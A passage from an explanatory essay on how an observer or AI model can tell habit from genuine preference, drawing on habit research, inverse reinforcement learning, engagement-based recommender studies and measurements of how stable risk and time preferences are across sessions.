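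The disagreement affects what an observer can infer about the past. If stored rewards drive the commuter's habit, the station road must at least have served him well once. If repetition alone can form a habit, he may have copied the route from a colleague in his first week and never had any reason to favour it.

Habit may also explain Alice's visit to the doughnut shop. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes a smoker who decides to quit after a diagnosis of lung disease but finds it hard to resist when they see the packet, because the stored value of smoking is still high. The paper shows that mixing stored and planned values can reverse a person's ranking of two options, even if the habit and planning systems both discount the future exponentially at the same rate. If the sight of the shop sets off an old habit, Alice may value lunch far more than an observer who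 assumes hyperbolic discounting would think possible.

### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

The standard test for habit, outcome devaluation, comes from research on rats. In a version by Adams that Gershman and colleagues describe, rats first learn to press a lever for food. The experimenter then removes the lever and makes the rats ill after they eat that food, so that they no longer want it. When the lever returns, moderately trained rats stop pressing it, but extensively trained rats continue.

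The experimenter delivers no food during the test. Otherwise the rats could learn during it that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and the test would measure how fast they learn. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed as much as rats that still liked them while no pellets arrived, but pressed less once pellets arrived again. Their earlier pressing would have been a poor guide to how much they wanted the food.

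Researchers have struggled to reproduce this result in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press keys for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. Three days of training left volunteers less sensitive to this change than one day did. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments that looked for such an effect of longer training, two of them with the same snack task, and none found it.

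The other standard test changes the link between action and reward, so that responding now prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) also failed to detect habits with this test, in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. One recent exception is *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), which used a phone game and found more habitual behaviour after longer training.

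An observer can also make the opposite mistake and take a preference for a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many supposedly habitual volunteers in the snack experiments still wanted the snack, since a person who is full can collect food for later. They trained 107 students to press keys for money, for one day or three, and then announced that one of the two outcomes would now cost money.

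Most students cut back on the costly outcome (31 of 55 after one day of training and 40 of 52 after three). The other 36 changed their behaviour much less and rated the costly outcome as more pleasant than the rest did. Some had apparently misunderstood the announcement. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed two of the snack experiments and found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less were more likely to keep pressing for it. The link was clear in one dataset and only just detectable in the other.

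### Stale popcorn

De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, argues that habits are hard to study partly because of how psychologists define them. They usually define a habit by its cause, as behaviour that a stimulus triggers without a goal. To establish that an action is a habit, they must therefore show that no goal caused it, which is difficult because goals can't be observed directly.

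Devaluation is better at detecting goal-directed behavior than habit. If people stop acting when an outcome loses its value, they were probably pursuing that outcome. If they carry on, they may be acting from habit, but the researcher may also have failed to make the outcome unattractive, tested too few people, or devalued the wrong goal.

De Houwer illustrates the last possibility with a study of cinema-goers. People who often ate popcorn at the cinema kept eating it when it was stale, while those who seldom ate it there stopped. The regulars may have been acting out of habit, or they may have felt that a film isn't complete without popcorn, in which case stale popcorn still gave them something they wanted.

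An observer would be wrong, on either account, to conclude that the regulars liked stale popcorn. The regulars may have liked having popcorn during a film, though, and that could well be a persistent preference. The commuter could have a similar reason for taking the station road, such as not having to think about his route after a long day.

De Houwer accepts that if further studies find no support for the hidden goal, researchers should call the behaviour habitual rather than insist that some goal must exist. He also suggests defining habits by features that are easier to check, such as speed or people's feeling that they have little control. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) keep the usual definition and give the example of a professor who sets off along his normal path across campus although it is blocked, then notices and changes course. In their view, habit started him walking and a goal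 redirected him. They acknowledge that some researchers think goals drive all human action, which would make the first part of his walk goal-directed too.

### Ten walks home

Even an observer who accepts that habit and liking are different causes can't tell which is at work by watching more of the same walks. Suppose the two explanations start at even odds, and either would lead the commuter to take the station road on 95 percent of days. Ten walks in a row along that road then have a probability of $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60, under both explanations, so the odds don't change, just as they didn't with the smoker's lunch breaks. Unlike the explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, habit and liking would lead to different behavior in some situations, and the observer can look for such a situation.

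The opening of the shortcut doesn't help the observer tell liking from habit, because a man who likes the station road will probably stay on it, and so will a man with a strong habit. His staying does count against a third explanation, that he only wants to get home quickly and knows about the path. If the observer gives the three explanations equal priors and puts the chance of staying at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, the third falls from one in three to about 3 percent, while the other two remain equally likely.

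He may also not have realised that the path leads home. In a famous experiment, rats whose usual way to food was blocked appeared to choose a direct route they had never used. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026) pools research based on that experiment and finds little evidence of such spontaneous shortcuts. If animals often lack the mental map that a shortcut requires, the commuter may keep to the station road because he doesn't know the path is a shortcut, rather than out of habit or preference.

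Removing the cue for the habit is more informative. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews experiments suggesting that habits depend more on their context than goal-directed actions do. Suppose the commuter's employer moves him to a building across the street. He now leaves by another door, and both routes are equally easy to reach. Say that he would go back to the station road with probability 0.8 if he likes it and 0.3 if he had only a habit. If he does go back, the probability that he likes it is

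$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

If he takes the park path instead, the probability falls to 0.22. One walk after the move provides more evidence than a thousand walks before it.

This works only if the move removed the cue. *Learnt effects of environmental cues on transport-related walking* reports two studies in which large changes to the appearance of commuters' surroundings had no effect on how many used the escalator, but adding health messages to the designs did. In two later studies, the design alone disrupted escalator use after it had appeared together with a successful campaign for the stairs. Commuters had evidently been responding to something other than the general look of their surroundings.

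The commuter's real cue might have survived the move, for example because it is the crossing at the end of the street. With the cue intact, he would go back with probability 0.95 whether he likes the road or has a habit. If there is an even chance that the cue survived, his overall chance of returning becomes 0.875 if he likes the road and 0.625 if he has a habit. Seeing him return then raises the probability that he likes the road only to 0.58.

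### Testing for habit within one session

An assistant can't move its user to another building, but it can make smaller changes. For the consultant who still sorts hotels by lowest price although she no longer has a tight travel allowance, it could run three tests in a single booking session.

| Test | What the assistant does | What would suggest habit | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
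| Changed layout | Moves the sorting menu to another part of the page | She no longer sorts by price | She can't find the menu |
| Response time | Records how long she takes to click | She sorts by price when she clicks at once, but not when she pauses | She is less sure what she wants on the occasions when she pauses |
| Devalued outcome | Tells her that a client will pay for any room | She still sorts by price | She wants to save the client money, or missed the message |

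The devaluation test is more convincing when the behaviour changes than when it stays the same. If a user stops sorting by price once somebody else is paying, she was probably trying to save her own money, though the test doesn't show how long she will keep that goal.

The evidence on response time is mixed. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which one group practised four key presses about 4,000 times over four days and another practised about 40 times. After the researchers swapped two of the keys, the first group reverted to the old keys more often than the second when people had to respond very quickly. With more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the groups did not differ, which suggests that an old habit can persist without showing in unhurried behaviour.

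In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of test with devaluation. All participants completed 1,440 training trials over six days. For 28 of them, the correct responses to two pictures then changed. These participants often gave the old response when they had the least time to prepare, between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds. They did so 28 percentage points less often when they had more than 1.1 seconds.

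The other 29 had to stop responding to pictures whose outcome had lost its value. They made slightly more of these unwanted responses when they had longer to prepare, partly because people under severe time pressure tended not to respond at all. After Rafei and colleagues adjusted for that, extra time reduced habitual responding, but far less than in the first group. Some participants had also forgotten which picture went with which outcome, so an apparent habit could be a lapse of memory.

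A quick click is also ambiguous because, as Gershman and colleagues note, people decide fast when they are confident or when one option is much better than the rest. If the consultant sorts by price within half a second, she may be acting on habit, or she may have already known she wanted the cheapest room when she opened the page. To tell which, the assistant would have to compare her quick choices with her slow ones, and most sessions contain too few of either.

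### Asking why

The assistant could ask her why she sorts by price, but people are poor judges of how much habit affects them. Mazar and Wood (2022) studied this in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, with 112 American students who drank coffee and 809 adults in an online experiment.

Miller's *Wake up and smell the habit* describes a study in which coffee drinkers thought tiredness was about twice as important as habit in making them drink coffee. The researchers then recorded their coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week and found that habit had just as strong an influence as tiredness.

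In the online experiment, participants recalled a happy, sad or neutral memory and then practised pressing two keys, one for "yes" and one for "no". Some practised "no" much more. The researchers then asked participants to help by completing some extra trials, and they answered with the same keys. Those who had practised "no" more were more likely to refuse. Participants tended to credit their mood when explaining their answers, although the practice had mattered far more.

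People still made the error when offered a reward for accuracy, and they made it when judging others as well as themselves. In an article for CNN (2022), Mazar and Wood suggest that people find habit an unsatisfying explanation, so they look for a more compelling one, such as needing coffee to clear a foggy head.

The online experiment is especially hard for an observer to interpret, because a few minutes of pressing a key changed how often people refused to help, and a refusal looks like fairly direct evidence of what someone wants. Anyone who recorded the refusals as unhelpfulness would have been partly recording the effect of the experimenters' training schedule.

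Still, the coffee drinkers may have been right that they liked coffee, even though they were wrong about what made them drink it. Similarly, the consultant might give a good answer to "Would you pay 30 euros more for a quieter room?" even if they answer "Why did you sort by price?" poorly.

### The first acceptable option

Rules of thumb can look like preferences for much the same reason. Suppose a booking form comes with breakfast already ticked, and a traveller leaves it ticked. He may want breakfast, or he may accept whatever a form suggests. If he would leave it ticked with probability 0.95 in either case, his booking is no evidence for one explanation over the other, and ten more bookings on the same form wouldn't help.

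Changing the default separates the two explanations. Suppose the form appears with breakfast unticked. If he would tick the box with probability 0.8 when he wants breakfast and 0.05 when he just accepts defaults, seeing him tick it raises the probability that he wants breakfast from 0.5 to 0.94. This is much stronger evidence than the commuter's return to the station road, because someone who just accepts defaults would rarely tick the box. Shuffling a list likewise separates a preference for an item from a habit of picking the first one or, as the traveller with the 100-euro limit does, the first acceptable one.

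People can stay for a long time with an option that is merely good enough. In February 2014, a strike on the London Underground forced many commuters to try other routes. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The upside of London Tube strikes*, found that about one in 20 kept their new route after the strike ended. Their daily journeys before the strike would have looked like a firm preference for the old route, yet they gave it up once they had tried another.

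In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems report that the effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more, so poor information was part of the reason. The effort of searching for a better route was unlikely to explain everything, and they argue in their working paper, *The benefits of forced experimentation*, that people experiment too little in normal times.

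Not everyone who went back to the old route necessarily preferred it. The strike removed the usual route for a while, then restored it with all the cues that prompt the habit. To separate preference from habit, an observer needs a change that removes those cues but leaves the route open.

### Routines in inverse reinforcement learning

People also plan using ready-made sequences of actions. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi without ever thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be fastest. Cundy and Filan (2018) use this example in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to warn that an observer who assumes the traveller compared every option may conclude that he likes sitting in taxis.

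Their alternative is a model of a person who applies softmax choice to routines as well as to single actions. A routine is a sequence of steps that the person carries out as a unit, such as driving to work. The observer sees the steps but not how the person grouped them, so the model adds up the probabilities of all the groupings that could have produced the observed path:

$$P(\text{path} \mid \text{reward}) = \sum_i P(\text{path} \mid \text{grouping}_i)\, P(\text{grouping}_i \mid \text{reward})$$

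A taxi driver's workplace is one street beyond a busy square. When a passenger asks for the square, the driver goes to his workplace out of habit and then turns back. The detour adds two steps, each of which lowers his utility by 1. An observer who doesn't know about the habit and assumes $\beta = 1$ expects a driver who doesn't particularly like that street to make the detour with probability 0.12. If the driver enjoys the street enough to offset the loss, the probability is 0.5. Five such trips therefore multiply the observer's odds that he enjoys it by about 1,300. The odds don't change if the observer knows about the habit and the habit makes the detour equally likely whether or not the driver enjoys the street.

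Cundy and Filan simulated a driver of this kind on a grid of 25 squares, some of which might be free to enter. They gave the observer five journeys and a range of routines the driver might have. Their method assigned a probability of 0.55 to the driver's true reward function, while the standard method assigned less than 0.03. In a related test, additional journeys lowered the probability that the standard method assigned to the true reward function.

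Cundy and Filan then turned to real people playing Wikispeedia, a game where players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The observer sees a player's first few clicks and has to tell which of two equally distant articles is the target. Adding routines for reaching popular pages, such as "United States" or "Europe", raised average accuracy from 62 to 66 percent. The best fit had around 150 routines, which they think is a plausible number of topics for a player to know well.

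The gain is much smaller than in the simulation, where the driver behaved exactly as the model assumed. The number of ways to group a path also grows exponentially with the number of possible routines, which makes the method impractical when there are many. Cundy and Filan could work out both the routines and the rewards only on the small grid.

Their model also assumes that people choose a routine for its results. That fits the taxi driver, who wants to reach the square, but fits the consultant less well if she sorts by price only because the booking page has appeared. The model would give a low value to a routine that brings her nothing she wants, and so predict that she rarely uses it. To explain why she uses it every time, the model would have to infer that she likes cheap rooms.

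## A long scrolling session: engagement as evidence of what a user wants

Social media platforms choose what to show largely by predicting engagement, meaning measurable behaviour such as clicking, replying or continuing to watch. They can therefore misjudge millions of people, much as an observer might mistake the consultant's habit for a love of cheap rooms.

Suppose Nora and Omar each open a video app and watch ten clips. Nora wants to see all ten. Omar has had enough after two, but this kind of clip makes him start another before he has thought about leaving. The app records ten clips for each of them.

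### Two ways to watch ten clips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user like Omar as two decision-makers. The impulsive System 1 reacts only to the clip on the screen, while the reflective System 2 compares the whole session with whatever else the user could be doing.

After each clip, system 1 continues automatically with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. The chance that system 2 still wants more after each clip is $q$. Once it has had enough, further clips are worth nothing to the user. The average number of clips in a session is

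$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term counts the clips the user wants, and the second counts those they watch after they have had enough. If Nora has $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0$, she watches ten clips on average and wants all of them. If Omar has $q = 0.5$ and $p = 8/9$, he also watches ten on average but wants only two.

A single session hardly helps an observer tell whether a viewer is like Nora or like Omar. Under this model, Nora watches exactly ten clips in 3.9 percent of her sessions and Omar in 4.4 percent of his. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a ten-clip session would put the probability that the viewer is like Omar at 0.53.

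With enough sessions, the observer could tell these two apart, because Nora leaves after a single clip almost twice as often as Omar. But swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. Priya, with $q = 8/9$ and $p = 1/2$, watches ten clips per session on average and wants nine of them. Her session lengths have the same distribution as Omar's, so the observer could not tell Priya from Omar by session length alone, however many sessions it recorded.

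### Who comes back

The model gives system 2 the decision to open the app in the first place. It assumes that users can judge how a session will turn out on average, much as Beth foresaw that she would give in at the doughnut shop. If a clip that the user wants is worth $v$ on average, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ elsewhere, the expected net benefit of a session is

$$\frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

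Suppose $v = 3$ and $W = 1$. Nora gains 20 from an average session, so she keeps coming back. Omar gains 4 from the two clips he wants and loses 8 on the others, so he stays away. We can tell them apart by whether they return, though not by their average session length.

A return is less informative when the clips are better. If $v = 6$, Nora gains 50 and Omar gains 2, so both come back. Omar's return shows that the app is worth opening for him on balance, but he still watches eight clips he doesn't want.

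A company that looks only at session length can drive Omar away while trying to please him. Suppose $v$ is 3, $q$ stays at 0.5, and the company keeps making its clips more moreish because each change lengthens his sessions.

| $p$ | Clips per session | Net benefit to Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | None, because he stays away | 0 |

The company would see his engagement rise steadily until he quit. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company only wants happy users, so greed doesn't cause this. If users differ in what else they could be doing, some will quit earlier than others, and the company could treat longer sessions among fewer returning users as a warning.

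More engagement is sometimes a good sign. If the clips get better and nothing else changes, Nora stays longer and benefits more. But engagement can be misleading even when content isn't moreish. A single video that teaches a recipe might be worth 10 and take 1 unit of time, for a net benefit of 9. A series of five videos worth 2 each would keep the viewer five times as long, for a net benefit of 5.

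The company could also learn something by interrupting a session. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest breaks because they assume that a break lets system 2 take over. Suppose the app pauses before the fourth clip, and the clips are good enough that both Nora and Omar use the app. At the pause, Nora wants the fourth clip and stays, while Omar still wants more with a probability of only 0.16. An observer who started with even odds and saw the viewer continue would be 85 percent sure that the viewer was like Nora. In the model, only someone like Omar would leave at the pause, but real people might also leave because the pause annoyed them.

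### Learning from return visits

In this model, a user either always finds the app worth opening or never does. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, replace that choice with a visit rate that rises and falls. Each session makes further visits more likely for a while, partly through impulse and partly because the user got something useful from it. They assume that the effect of impulse fades faster. The visit rate at time $t$ is

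$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t'<t}\left[\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the user's base rate, and the sum runs over past sessions at times $t'$. A session triggers on average $\alpha_1$ extra visits through impulse and $\alpha_2$ through usefulness, and both numbers depend on what the user saw. The two effects fade at rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$.

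Most of the simulations used $\beta_1 = 4$ and $\beta_2 = 1$. If time is measured in days and $\alpha_1$ equals $\alpha_2$, impulse adds four times as much as usefulness to the visit rate immediately after a session. A day later, usefulness adds five times as much as impulse. Omar therefore more probably got something out of the app if he comes back the next evening than if he reopens it within minutes, when he may still be acting on impulse.

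Agarwal and colleagues prove that the two effects can be separated with enough data if the effects fade at different rates, the content is varied, and what the app shows does not depend on when the user visited before. A recommender that learns from each visit would break the last condition.

They tested the method only on simulated users. Choosing items by inferred usefulness gave users the highest benefit the simulation allowed, while choosing by engagement gave close to half of that, even when impulse and usefulness conflicted only slightly. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the method could no longer distinguish useful content from content that only made users want more.

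The test of different fading rates used about a million sessions from one simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users, which would be quicker but reveal less about each user.

The method also assumes that there is no long-term addiction, in which people keep returning whether or not they benefit. The smoker's daily return to cigarettes would make them look useful. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that people who benefit from a platform tend to keep using it, and they expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement on average, even if the model is only roughly right.

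### The smart pantry

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue more broadly that predicting behaviour is different from inferring a mental state. They imagine a smart pantry that records what its owner eats and restocks itself. It never runs out of milk, and it orders samples of new foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner can't resist Doritos, so they used to keep only a few small bags at home. The pantry gradually replaces these with large bags, and the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to.

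The pantry predicts behaviour well, since the owner eats what it orders. But better predictions would not help it identify what the owner wants, as with Christiano's perfect model of the smoker. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem, because the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to the mental state behind it. Doing so requires a theory of how mental states lead to behaviour.

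Kleinberg and Mullainathan are more optimistic than Christiano about partial solutions. For example, people tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down, and search engines have improved their rankings by accounting for this.

A small survey might also help to interpret a larger record of behaviour. Suppose it found that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mostly don't mind. The pantry could then treat owners in these two groups differently without asking each of them, though it would still be wrong about a 50-year-old who has no regrets.

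The owner's old shopping habits are useful evidence too. Buying small bags, like Beth's detour, limits what the buyer can do later. But the owner did buy some Doritos, so it would also be a mistake for the pantry to stock none.

### Quick scrolling and careful friending

If impulsive behaviour is a poor guide to what people want, algorithms that learn from it should make larger errors than those that learn from careful choices. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) looked for this difference on Facebook by studying people's favouritism towards their own group, which psychologists find is often stronger in snap decisions.

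Agan and colleagues compared two Facebook tools. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people mostly scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, which users consider more carefully. In a survey of 300 people, users reported more deliberation about friend suggestions on all nine measures.

| | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| Users audited in the US | 662 | 436 |
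| What users rated | How much they wanted to see each post | How familiar they were with each person |
| Lower ranking for people of another race | Yes | Not detectable |

In the US audit, users shared their screens while researchers recorded the first 60 posts in each feed and noted the apparent race of each friend who had posted. Users rated each post on a seven-point scale for how much they wanted to see it. According to Kleinberg and Mullainathan's summary, users seemed to value posts by friends of their own race and friends of another race equally. Yet among posts that users rated alike, the feed ranked those by friends of another race lower. Posts by same-race friends in the bottom quarter of the ratings ranked nearly as high as posts by other-race friends in the next quarter up.

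An audit among Hindus and Muslims in India found the same pattern. The feed ranked posts by friends of the other religion lower, while the friend suggestions showed no detectable bias.

Users may have hidden their prejudices when rating posts. Agan and colleagues asked 50 participants what they thought the study was about, and none mentioned race. They also argue that a wish to look unprejudiced should have affected ratings of friend suggestions in the same way. This argument is less convincing, because users rated only how familiar the suggested people were, which gave them little reason to hide a prejudice. The two tools also differ in other ways, and the researchers could not see how Facebook had built either one.

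Laboratory experiments test the effect of haste more cleanly, but their results are mixed. In the first, 981 people chose films recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. Participants in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. For those with plenty of time, the difference was 1.4 points and only weakly significant. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the difference was 0.5 points for those in a hurry and 0.8 points for those with plenty of time, and neither was statistically significant.

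Agan and colleagues then trained ranking algorithms on these choices. In both experiments, the algorithm trained on hurried choices favoured recommenders from the user's own group more than the algorithm trained on unhurried choices did. In the second experiment, it placed films from those recommenders 3.3 positions higher than the others, compared with 1.9 for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices. Averaging over many people can expose a small bias, so an algorithm may reproduce one that would be invisible in any single user's session.

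In a trial registration also called *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) describes a larger version of the experiment with 3,200 white men. Some of the hurried participants get one minute rather than five. The registration, last updated in July 2025, contains no results.

### Tweets that people wanted to see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter to find out whether people want what an engagement-based feed gives them. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed of each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

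Users rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's, and those tweets expressed much more anger. Twitter's experiments had shown that users spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so engagement and stated preference differ most clearly on political tweets.

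The researchers also ranked each user's tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-based feed, but mostly because the ranking removed tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same.

On Facebook, favouritism towards one's own group appeared in the rankings but not in what users said they wanted. On Twitter, asking people what they wanted seemed to increase this favouritism. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse. But the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and with a larger pool, people might have picked civil tweets from their opponents.

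*Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported greater well-being, and afterwards they used Facebook 22 percent less than before. Morewedge and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the earlier use was habitual. A record of the users' earlier sessions would not have shown this.

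### Whether the reflective self is the real one

People's stated preferences can be aspirations that they don't act on. Morewedge and colleagues note that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films but watch lowbrow ones, which they describe as a conflict between "shoulds" and "wants". Someone who saves documentaries for years and watches sitcoms every evening has two persistent patterns, and it isn't obvious that the watch list is the better guide to what to recommend tonight.

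Morewedge and colleagues therefore advise against simply replacing behavioural data with stated preferences. They add that people, like the coffee drinkers, often can't explain their intuitive choices. They recommend combining the two kinds of data and using the differences between them to find where behaviour is misleading.

Someone still has to decide which kind of evidence should take priority when the two conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly choose system 2 and treat its preferences as the user's actual ones. Their formula therefore gives no value to the clips Omar watches after he has had enough. If we instead counted 1.5 units of pleasure for each of the eight extra clips, an average session with $v = 3$ and $W = 1$ would leave him 8 units better off instead of 4 units worse off. The number of clips he watches doesn't show which calculation is right.

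Simulations can avoid the question because the researchers decide what is good for the user. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users who combine habit with planning. They classified each user as healthy or addicted by comparing the user's behaviour with the best long-term behaviour under the rewards they had set. When the recommender maximised engagement, most of the users who found most content addictive developed addictive behaviour. Adding a second component that earned a reward when the user left the content alone substantially reduced addictive behaviour. To do the same for real people, a company would first have to know when leaving content alone was better for them.

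Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose that algorithms help people work out for themselves what they would choose after considering all the available information as carefully as they can. This respects differences between people better than a rule that pushes everyone towards shorter sessions, but it still treats their careful judgement as final. An app using this approach might ask Omar, before showing him any clips, how long he wants to stay. He might say ten minutes because that sounds sensible, and still be glad afterwards that he stayed for twenty.

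## The same person measured on another day: how stable preferences are across sessions

If the app asked Omar again tomorrow, he might say half an hour. Whether an observer relies on what people say or what they do, a single session shows only one day's answer. Psychologists test how well such an answer holds on another day by measuring the same people twice. Test-retest reliability is how closely the two measurements agree, usually expressed as a correlation. It is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 if the first measurement doesn't help predict the second.

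### A day of gambles, repeated after six months

Some of the best evidence concerns people's willingness to take risks. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) spent a day testing each of 1,507 adults, aged 20 to 36, in Basel and Berlin on 39 measures. Twenty-two were self-reports of attitudes, such as whether people generally take risks or try to avoid them. Eight asked how often people did risky things like gambling or taking drugs. The other nine came from choice tasks, most of which paid real money. These tasks included lotteries and a game in which players pump up a virtual balloon that may burst. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures.

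| Type of measure | Average correlation with the same measure six months later | Average correlation with other measures of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported attitudes | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Self-reported risky activities | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Choice tasks | 0.46 | 0.08 |

The choice tasks are the closest to what an assistant observes, and they were the least reliable. People who were cautious in the balloon task were fairly likely to be cautious in it again six months later, but their caution barely predicted how they would choose between lotteries the same afternoon. A persistent preference has to hold across situations as well as days, so the second column matters as much as the first.

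Frey and colleagues suggest that self-reports are more stable because people answer them by remembering typical episodes, whereas a choice task records one new episode. Self-reports might also be stable because people just repeat a fixed idea of themselves. Against this, Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew the participants, while choice tasks correlated with them at only about 0.1.

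They also calculated a general risk score from what the 39 measures had in common. People's general scores six months apart correlated at 0.85, higher than for almost any single measure, but the choice tasks contributed almost nothing to the general score.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same order in a much larger analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Using a model that separates random error from gradual change, they estimated reliability at 0.61 for self-reported attitudes, 0.60 for reported activities and 0.25 for choice tasks. Measures of different types correlated at about 0.1 or less. Unreliability explained hardly any of the differences in how well measures agreed, so longer or more careful choice tasks would probably not make their results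 agree more closely with self-reports.

### Fifty dollars next month

Patience is about as stable as behaviour in the choice tasks. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger (2015) asked visitors to a free tax-preparation centre in Boston to make 22 choices between a smaller sum sooner and 50 dollars later. One participant in ten received the money from one of these choices. The researchers ran the experiment in 2007 and again in 2008 and collected 1,446 usable sets of answers, but only 203 people supplied a usable set in both years.

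The participants hardly changed as a group. In each year, around 55 percent preferred $35 immediately to $50 in a month, but only about 40 percent preferred $35 in six months to $50 in seven. Some of them evidently preferred the smaller sum only when they could have it immediately, as a hyperbolic discounter would.

Individuals changed more. The 203 people who took part twice made the same choice in 73 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, and their choices in the two years correlated at 0.46. Meier and Sprenger also used each person's choices to calculate a monthly discount rate, which correlated at only 0.25 between the years. The inferred trait was therefore less stable than the choices used to calculate it. This may be partly because the calculation used just three numbers per person and did not account for careless choices.

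Income, employment, family size and changes in them explained at most about 8 percent of the variation in how people's measured patience changed, even though tax records showed that more than 40 percent of the 203 participants had seen their income rise or fall by at least 30 percent.

Noise alone could account for much of the instability. Meier and Sprenger simulated people whose preferences never changed but who sometimes chose at random. With about as much noise as earlier studies had found, the simulated choices correlated at 0.45 between the two years, almost the same as the real choices. With the much higher noise they had estimated from their own data, the correlation was only 0.09. They think the noise estimate was too high because it came from fitting a single set of preferences to very different people.

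### How much weight one session deserves

Averaging over several occasions makes people look much more consistent. Meier and Sprenger note that single personality measures usually correlate at 0.3 or less from one occasion to another, especially over long intervals. In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein showed that several kinds of response become more reliable when averaged over more occasions. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) reports the same pattern in records of 3,512 occasions in the lives of 42 people, with each person's averages stable even though single responses were inconsistent.

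The number of occasions matters more than the number of choices. Suppose an assistant wants to know how much extra a new user will generally pay for a quiet hotel room. Each of her choices reflects her usual premium, something about that day, such as a bad night's sleep, and noise in the single choice. Write $V_{\text{person}}$ for how much usual premiums vary between people, $V_{\text{session}}$ for how much one person varies from day to day, and $V_{\text{noise}}$ for the noise in a choice, all as variances. After $n$ choices in one session, the session deserves a weight of

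$$w = \frac{V_{\text{person}}}{V_{\text{person}} + V_{\text{session}} + V_{\text{noise}}/n}$$

The assistant's best guess starts at the average for all users and moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards what this user did. This is Bayes' rule with the population as the prior, assuming that all three kinds of variation follow bell curves.

Suppose the variances are 1 for users' usual premiums, 1 for days and 4 for single choices. These could correspond to standard deviations of 10, 10 and 20 euros. If the average user pays 20 euros extra and this user's choices point to 40, the assistant should conclude the following.

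| Evidence | Calculation | Weight | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | 1/(1 + 1 + 4) | 0.17 | 23 euros |
| 100 choices in one session | 1/(1 + 1 + 0.04) | 0.49 | 30 euros |
| 100 choices spread over ten sessions | 1/(1 + 0.1 + 0.04) | 0.88 | 38 euros |

More choices within one session reduce only the noise. Even a million could not raise the weight above 0.5, because a temporary influence such as a bad night's sleep would affect all of them. Spreading the same hundred choices over ten days also divides the session variance by ten.

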